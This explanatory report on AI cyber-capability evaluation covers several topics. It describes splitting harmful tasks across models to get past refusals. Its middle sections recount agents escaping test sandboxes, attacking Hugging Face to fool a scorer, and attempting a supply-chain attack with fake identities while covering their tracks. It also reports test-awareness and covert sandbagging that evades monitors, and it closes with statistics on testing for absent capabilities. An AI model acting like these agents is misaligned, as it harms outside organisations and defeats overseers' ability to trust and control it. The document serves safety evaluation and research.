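*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that separately tested models can be unsafe together. It considers an attacker who chooses, at each turn, which model from a set to use and what to ask it. The attacker succeeds by obtaining the harmful result within a fixed number of turns. A standard evaluation covers only the case in which the set contains one model.

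The researchers paired a skilled model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied. The skilled model did the work that was difficult but harmless in itself, and the weaker one did the easy but harmful part. In one experiment, they tried to produce working programs with deliberate security flaws, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved none of them alone.

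| Weaker model | Alone, in one request | Alone, with the work divided | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Dividing the work helped little when the same model did every part, so most of the gain came from combining two models. The gain varied widely. Llama 2 70B went from almost always failing to succeeding 43% of the time, while Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak to make much use of the help. On 130 tasks that required a hacking script, Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time alone and 21.5% with Claude 3 Opus.

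Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 judged the answers, because experts would have cost too much. GPT-4 may have misjudged some programs, but its errors would have to be very uneven to produce a jump from 3% to 43%. Each task needed only one program, so the experiment did not test whether two models could complete a long attack.

Claude failed mainly because it refused, while the weaker models failed mainly because they lacked skill. The result therefore challenges safeguard tests more directly than capability evaluations, in which testers usually switch refusals off. A capability evaluation of one model already covers what other models could add if that model is better than the others at every step, but models often have different strengths. In RangeFactory, for example, Kimi-K3 completed some of the attacks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed to complete. Two such models together can be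 more capable than either alone, even when there are no safeguards to get around.

### Later tests and a real case

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) has since tested the claim on newer systems. It measured how much a strong model adds to what an attacker could do with weaker ones, using difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that the strong models consistently refused. Dividing the work was more effective than the best jailbreaks tested. The researchers also built a monitor that looked for patterns across separate conversations, but attackers could often still avoid detection.

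*Magnet* (2026) compared harmful requests made in one message, in one conversation and across separate sessions, in 1,080 runs on nine models. Attacks spread over several sessions succeeded 37.4% of the time on average and were refused less often, but for some models splitting the attack made no real difference. The results for individual models are rough because each combination of model, method and scenario had only 20 runs. *Magnet* claims only that splitting attacks across sessions works on some models, but argues that this is enough reason to monitor each user or organisation across sessions. A safeguard test confined to one conversation could not show whether such monitoring works.

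Attackers already use several companies' models together. AWS found that the low-skilled attacker in its report used one model as the main planner and tool developer, and another for extra help inside particular networks. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker used Claude for planning, tool development and problem-solving, and GPT to process stolen data and write structured reports.

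OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The accounts may be compatible if the models refused some requests and carried out others that looked like ordinary data processing. In that case, OpenAI's models could have helped the campaign without performing a recognisable attack.

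### Why developers seldom test this before release

Uplift trials take too long for most release schedules. RAND ran its trial from September to January and published the results in late May. By then, agents had solved the challenges that defeated almost all of the trial's participants. A trial with two groups of 110 novices, with each novice working eight hours, would take 1,760 hours of participants' time, not counting recruitment and supervision. Testers who get a model days before its release can't run such a trial. Uplift trials in biology have the same delay.

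To test models together, evaluators could stop one partway through a range, save the state of the network and let another continue, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With five models, there are 20 ways to choose which one starts and which one finishes. If the handover can happen at three different points, ten attempts at each combination would take 600 runs. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $100,000, compared with $8,400 for ten attempts by each model alone.

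Developers also can't switch off the safeguards on a competitor's closed model. They can test their own model together with open-weight ones, but only a body such as AISI that has special access to several companies' models could test the strongest closed models together without safeguards.

Even tests of every combination of models would soon be out of date. If 20 models are already available, a new release creates 20 new pairs, some with models that passed their own evaluations months earlier. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is available.

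Tests of several copies of one model would be easier to arrange, since a single developer controls all the copies. Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench does not yet fully cover scenarios in which several model instances coordinate. Agents had already worked together in the Hugging Face intrusion.

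## Attacks the model was not asked to make

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to score better on security exercises that OpenAI had set them inside an isolated test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. A capability evaluation could not have predicted this, because it measures how well a model attacks a given target, not how often a model with some other goal will attack systems to achieve it.

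Suppose the freight company has a model prepare a nightly delivery report, and one evening the model's account can no longer open the customer database. The model could tell a member of staff, or it could search the shared drive, find the maintenance file, log in with the technician's password and finish the report. In the second case it would take much the same steps as the intruder, even though no intruder was involved.

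The chance that a model carries out an attack it was not asked to make on a given task is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A capability evaluation estimates only the chance of success. As models become able to break into more networks, a company's safety depends increasingly on how rarely they try.

Even rare misbehaviour adds up over many tasks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service's login details and used them to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

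OpenAI now says its safeguards must cover both malicious users and a model that acts without authorisation.

### From an isolated test to Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Each requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough for several days of work, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

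ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model.

Agents stuck on these exercises looked for other ways to succeed. They could all install software from the same internal package server, and on 8 July some noticed traces of other agents there. One left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

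The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

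| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | The agents set up a message board and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online |
| 11 July | The agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, then ran their own commands on them |
| 12 July | They gained administrator-level access to more of the company's systems; many agents stopped running |
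| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents |

Each step relied on something an earlier step had produced, so this was a complete attack chain, although no person had planned it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first of those systems to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

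Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives the number as around 17,600 and reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

Some agents coordinated the work, while others specialised in one part of the attack. A few ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise but would give the others useful information. A lone agent could not take that risk. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. A test of one copy of the model would therefore have underestimated what many copies did together.

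Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face has staff who respond to intrusions. They ended the attack, but only about two days after the agents first extracted private data. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped running early on 12 July. Nobody has established why, so the incident is poor evidence of how well human defenders can stop such a group.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, agents in training left one another notes on the package server and used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. An alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI then found the compromise and blocked the flaw. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents found another flaw.

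Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The testing caused the harm before any decision about release. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so a rule requiring safety tests before release would not have covered that model.

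### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, although early accounts said they were looking for answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to ExploitGym, and in August OpenAI still described the behaviour as an attempt to find solutions online.

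Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They began looking for a way to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked an outside company to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

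The investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events better, because an agent that can already generate the correct flag has little use for a list of answers. But the agents probably had more than one aim, since one leading agent was also acting on the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to exploit.

The evidence has limits too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They also could not run the main research model themselves.

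What testers should do next depends on the agents' motive. If the agents were looking for answers, testers could keep the answers off every system the agents might reach. If the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer on impossible exercises, testers should also check that each exercise has a solution and give agents an acceptable way to report one that has none.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment, so misunderstanding the rules does not explain it. They expected the attack to help the group find a way to cheat. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, which may have made the agents more willing to help, although the investigators did not examine this.

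The conditions of the test made the behaviour more likely. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. Evaluators need hard tasks and large token budgets to find out what a model can do, but together they give the model more reason and more time to look for a way around the rules.

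Cheating also makes capability scores less reliable. Submitting a flag obtained by cheating inflates an agent's score, but an agent that spends days trying to deceive the scorer may score too low because it neglects an exercise it could have solved. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The instructions and software around a model can change its behaviour considerably. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the software and system prompt (the standing instructions) from its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its level under the simpler prompts used in research tests. This result is reassuring for people who use the standard product, but less so for customers who write their own instructions and software.

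The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual mainly for its scale. METR had already recorded 44 cases in which AI agents escaped from tests, invented results or worked against their users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Misconfigured tests and real escapes

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

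Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent at a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install. The agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

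The runs influenced one another, so 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. One agent posted public messages inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had exposed, so models from two companies in effect shared resources without an attacker arranging it.

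AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The instructions said which networks the agents could attack, but not what they could do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. This error can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

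Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and operated the site using login details it found.

According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real organisations from test environments run by other companies. In one case, a model solved a capture-the-flag task by publishing a malicious software package, which real machines then downloaded and ran. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers disclosed all resulted from the same fault in one test scenario.

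Three cases in 141,000 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. A run without an internet connection can't reach a real organisation, whatever the model tries, so if any of the runs lacked a connection, the rate among those that had one was higher.

| Incident | How agents reached the internet | Why they attacked real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | They broke out through an unknown software flaw | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues |
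| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI allowed access | To find another way to solve the range |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | A setup error left access open | A model mistook a real site for its fictional target |

Only OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment designed to contain them, which shows that the models could defeat at least one set of barriers. In the Irregular incident, the model seems to have been attacking what it took to be its assigned target, so the incident reveals little about its willingness to exceed its instructions and nothing about its ability to escape. AISI's agents did go beyond their assignment, though AISI is not certain when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

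Testers can prevent setup errors by checking each environment before use, and customers can use contracts to require testers to re-check old runs when they discover a fault. An escape is harder to prevent because it may involve a flaw that nobody knows about, so testers need several independent barriers to contain a model that gets through one.

### AISI's supply-chain simulation

AISI then tested for this behaviour deliberately. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other models simulated the result of every command, so Astra could not reach a real system. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment. In some attempts it used fake identities, and in others it first made legitimate contributions to earn the developers' trust.

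According to Gooding's account of OpenAI's system card for Astra, this behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the prompt did not mention whether internet access was allowed. It still appeared in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the prompt explicitly prohibited internet access. The prohibition cut the rate by a factor of 30, but users won't always foresee which instructions to give.

AISI also looked closely at a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations. Astra considered the limits of its assignment in all of them. It tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising that they were automated. A safeguard that depends on the model asking first would have failed in those runs.

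In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that in its tests Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. On 28 September, however, AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because propensity tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet, and a model may stay within its authorised limits in one type of task and exceed them in another. But a developer that had seen only the first result could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

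### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Gooding reports that Apollo Research examined Astra in six simulated environments and found that it expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, said the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, given how often Astra recognised that it was being tested.

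A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model never falsifies data when it knows it is being tested. If it recognises the test in a share a of runs and falsifies data at rate r in the rest, testers will observe a rate of r × (1 − a). For an observed rate of 0.17%, the true rate outside recognised tests would be:

| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
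| 50.6% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 17% |

The correction would be small if Astra always wrote down when it suspected a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, or whether Astra behaves differently when it recognises a test.

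OpenAI also looks for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of focusing only on the task. OpenAI can measure this only when the model puts that reasoning into words. If the model acts on the reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The ExploitGym agents' attempts to deceive a scorer are a clear example of oversight gaming.

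A model that suspects it is being tested can also appear more dangerous than it is. Astra often suspected that AISI's supply-chain scenarios were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, the results would be weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI has begun further experiments to find out. Even a model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could attack a real one by mistake. AISI warns that other models have wrongly declared real environments to be simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

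Making tests more realistic may help, but disguising them is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these problems. It now says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The warning is sensible, but it makes the more favourable comparisons in the same document harder to rely on.

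### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. A skilled model could then score below the danger threshold in a capability evaluation.

To test whether it would notice deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly and used monitors to read the model's chain of thought. Gooding reports that the monitors caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. On the second benchmark, part of OpenAI's production monitoring system caught 2.1% of cases when Astra had the strongest instructions to avoid detection. OpenAI said that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

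These experiments measure a model's ability to hide poor effort when asked, and a model with that ability may never use it unprompted. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that told the model to evade them. Even so, a developer that relies on monitors to confirm honest effort can no longer treat a lack of alerts as strong evidence of it.

Sandbagging can only lower a capability score, so it casts no doubt on OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical. It becomes a problem when people rely on a low score for reassurance. For example, Astra succeeded at about half of Irregular's evasion tasks, and Haigh's advice to British organisations assumes that defenders can detect an attack by such a model. Nothing suggests that Astra held back on those tasks, but monitors this weak could not rule it out. The same doubt would apply to the whole evaluation of a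 future model that scored below the threshold.

### Safer tests and less realistic ones

Before the July incident, AISI allowed internet access in its cyber ranges by default. It now says staff must justify each decision to grant it. AISI is also adding finer controls over what agents can reach, checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. In July, agents took unsanctioned actions for about three days before general security monitoring raised an alarm. AISI has not announced a complete ban on internet access, although it ran Zero Energy offline.

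An offline test protects outsiders, but the model lacks things a real attacker would have, including passwords that people have carelessly published. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on such passwords. If OpenAI's containment had worked, the test would have been much safer, but its results would not have shown that the agents could complete that multi-stage attack.

Testers can put copies of useful tools and documents on a local server, but they can copy only what they think of, the same problem that designers of a range with planted routes face. They can also have other models simulate the internet, as AISI did in its supply-chain test. The tested model can then attack simulated strangers without harming anyone, but mistakes in the simulation may reveal the test, and real systems may respond differently.

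AISI hopes that finer network controls will keep tests realistic enough while still containing the agents. For example, a filter could let an agent download a tool but block it from posting messages or logging in to outside accounts. But OpenAI's package server was also a restricted connection, meant to supply software without giving agents full internet access, and the agents used it first to organise themselves and then to escape.

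## What repeated failures prove

Even in a realistic test, repeated failures don't prove that a model can't complete an attack. GPT-5.4 attempted The Last Ones ten times and never completed it, but its success rate could be very low rather than zero. Ten failures do make a high success rate implausible, and a short calculation gives an upper limit.

### The highest success rate that fits

Suppose a model completes an attack with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

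(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

GPT-5.4 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is therefore 26%, so its record is compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The last column is calculated with a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Doctors have used it for decades. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

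One of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples concerns a new dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye had one. The upper limit on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, 12 times the old dye's known risk, so 167 patients were too few to show that the new dye was even as safe as the old one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

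The true rate may be far below the upper limit, and testers' estimate of it should depend on what else they know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that after ten trials without an event, starting assumptions that statisticians consider neutral can give upper limits anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%. A realistic starting assumption about the new dye, based on the old one, lowered its upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. For a model that can't solve beginners' puzzles, ten failures on a range only confirm what testers had good reason to expect. GPT-5.4 solved about half of AISI's expert-level tasks, so a success rate of 5% or 10% on the range would not be surprising.

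The upper limit can also mislead people who treat it as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negative results and no false alarms. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% with the researchers' best estimate of that rate. A developer could make the same mistake by taking the 26% upper limit as GPT-5.4's success rate and concluding that Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, was hardly any better.

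### An attacker can try more often

Testers usually make far fewer attempts than a determined attacker could. The table compares 10 test attempts with 100 attacker attempts at the same true success rate.

| True success rate | All ten test attempts fail | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 3% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 35% | Over 99.9% |

If a model succeeds in 3% of attempts, testers who run ten attempts have only a 26% chance of seeing a success, so they would most likely report that the model never succeeded. An attacker who kept trying with the same model would almost certainly succeed eventually. The testers would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test, meaning how likely the test is to detect an ability that the model has.

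The attacker's 95% chance of success assumes that each attempt starts afresh, that nobody notices the failures, and that the success rate is the same on every target. If 3% is instead the model's average over many networks, and it always takes over 3% of them and never the rest, then 100 attempts on one network are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) contains an inequality which implies that 95% is a ceiling for 100 attempts on one target when success rates vary. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can reach that ceiling by making one attempt on each of 100 networks picked at random.

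Testers who make one attempt per network can't tell a model that succeeds 3% of the time on every network from one that always succeeds on 3% of networks and never on the rest, however many networks they use. Singh and Singh prove more generally that, apart from special cases, n attempts per task don't determine how often a model would succeed given more than n attempts, even with unlimited tasks. They illustrate this with public records of 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. When estimated from 16 attempts per problem, the chance of still failing after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one set of results and over 2,600 in another. A developer that wants to know how often an attacker would succeed given 100 attempts must therefore make 100 attempts on at least a sample of its tasks, or assume something about how success rates vary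 across tasks.

### How far to change one's mind

A developer can't work out from an upper limit alone how much a clean result should reassure it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a way to calculate this. The paper is a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, but Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and readers can check it.

Kaur writes about harmful answers to test prompts, but the reasoning also applies to completed attacks. It compares two hypotheses: either the model is dangerous and succeeds at a rate p_u, or its risk is acceptable and it succeeds at a lower rate p_s. If the model fails in all n attempts, the likelihood ratio is:

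[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Testers multiply their earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this number. With p_u at 1% and p_s at 0.5%, 138 failures in a row halve the odds. A tester who began with even odds would then see a one-in-three chance that the model succeeds at the 1% rate. The 138 failures shift the odds only this much because the two rates are so close. If p_s were zero, 69 failures would halve the odds.

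Testers need at least ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] attempts, all of which must fail, to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ. The table shows the number of attempts needed when the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one. Kaur calculated the figures for 1% and below, and the figure in the top row comes from the same formula.

| Dangerous rate | Attempts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
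|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 43 | 86 |
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A clean result can change the odds by the required factor only if the dangerous rate is at least a certain minimum, which depends on the number of attempts. With ten attempts, a clean result halves the odds only if the dangerous rate is about 12.6% or higher. With 100,000 attempts, which Kaur takes as the most anyone could afford, the minimum is 0.0014%, or about one success in 72,000 attempts. Kaur argues that for rarer dangers, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

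The required factor depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a developer starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, it should release the model only after test results have cut those odds a hundredfold. At a dangerous rate of 1%, that takes 915 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about $154,000.

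Kaur also compares a clean result with a single success as evidence. With 520 attempts, the two are equally strong if a dangerous model would succeed in about 0.13% of them, and the clean result is stronger if that rate is higher. At 1%, a clean result cuts the odds that the tested model is dangerous about 14-fold. A single success would also lower those odds, because testers would expect about five successes from a dangerous model and two or three from an acceptable one.

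This follows from comparing two models that can both carry out the attack. A developer that wants to rule out the capability needs to know instead whether the model can carry out the attack at all. Testers can settle that question with one reproducible success, but not with any number of failures.

### Planning a test for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* starts from a policy limit instead of a pair of hypotheses. The developer names a success rate it considers dangerous, and testers ask whether the results justify concluding that the model's true rate is lower. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported a capability as absent lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

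A test that requires zero successes can also fail a model whose true success rate is below the dangerous level. If that level is 1%, testers need 299 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the model's rate is lower. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. After one success, testers need 473 attempts in total, with no further successes, to reach the same conclusion. Testers should therefore decide in advance how many successes to tolerate and plan for the extra attempts.

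Testers can run fewer attempts by recalculating the odds after each one and stopping when the odds cross a limit set beforehand. If they are comparing success rates of 1% and 0.5%, each failure lowers the odds of the higher rate by about half a percent and each success doubles them, so one success offsets 138 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that a sequential test of this type needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

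Testing for several capabilities creates more chances to miss one. Suppose a model has ten dangerous skills, each with a success rate of 1%, and testers make 299 independent attempts at each. They have a 5% chance of missing any particular skill but a 40% chance of missing at least one. An attacker may need only one missed skill, for example when an accomplice can do the rest. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of skills, which raises the requirement from 299 attempts per skill to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes test, another standard correction.

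### What counts as one attempt

All these formulas count independent attempts, which are easy to overcount. A model may run thousands of commands in one attempt at a cyber range, but each command depends on what earlier ones revealed, so the whole attempt is one trial. Kaur applies the same rule to human experts, so an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each adapted to the last answer, has run one trial. Counting those probes as a hundred trials is the most likely way to misuse the formulas in the evaluator's favour.

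Separate runs on the same range aren't fully independent either. They share a network, a scaffold, a token budget and a planted route. If the route requires a technique that the model doesn't know, every run will fail for the same reason, and the 300th failure will be no more informative than the second. Kaur borrows a correction from survey research, in which groups of m results with a correlation of ρ between them reduce the effective number of trials:

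effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ten runs on one range with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.8 effective trials. It is only a rough guide, as Kaur notes, and it is hard to apply when testers need it most. If every run on every range fails, the results don't show how strongly the runs are correlated.

Evaluation awareness can make runs even more dependent on one another. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, that one decision determines the result of every run, however many times testers repeat the test.

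A failure is more informative if testers know how often a capable model succeeds in the same test. Kaur's formula still works if p_u is the chance that a dangerous model succeeds in the test and p_s is the chance that an acceptable one does. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, a single failure cuts those odds by only a third, although the dangerous model succeeds just as often.

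To measure the first of these chances, testers need a positive control, a model they already know to be capable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. AISI has unusually good positive controls for Zero Energy in the two Astra models, which succeeded in all 23 completed runs. The rule-of-three calculation, applied to failures instead of successes, puts the lower limit on their combined success rate at 88%. A new model with the same ability would then fail twice in a row at most 1.5% of the time, so two failures would be strong evidence that it is weaker than the Astra models on this network. They would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since a model could succeed far less often than Astra and still be dangerous.

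### Ten runs on one network, or one run on ten

Testers with time for ten runs can repeat one test or spread the runs over several networks. Two models could each take over the network in 10% of attempts on average, one because it has a 10% chance on every network and the other because it always succeeds on a tenth of networks and always fails on the rest.

| How testers use ten runs | Same chance everywhere: all fail | Always succeeds on a tenth of networks: all fail |
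|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on one network | 35% | 90% |
| Two runs on each of five networks | 35% | 59% |
| One run on each of ten networks | 35% | 35% |

In this example, spreading the runs across several networks never makes a success less likely, and for the uneven model it makes one much more likely. But networks are expensive to build. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, while another run on it costs a few hundred dollars at most, so testers have a strong incentive to repeat runs on the same network.

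Repeating a test on one network gives a more precise estimate of the model's success rate there, but no information about attack routes the network doesn't contain. After 300 failures on one test network, the upper limit on the model's success rate there is about 1%. But if a model either can or can't take over a given network, all 300 attempts count as one trial, and the upper limit on the share of networks it could take over is 95%. With two networks the limit is 78%, and with three it is 63%. Testers would need to see the model fail on 29 networks to bring the limit down to 10%. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two test networks. That is enough to compare the models' progress, but failure on both would be weak evidence about how many other networks a model could take over.

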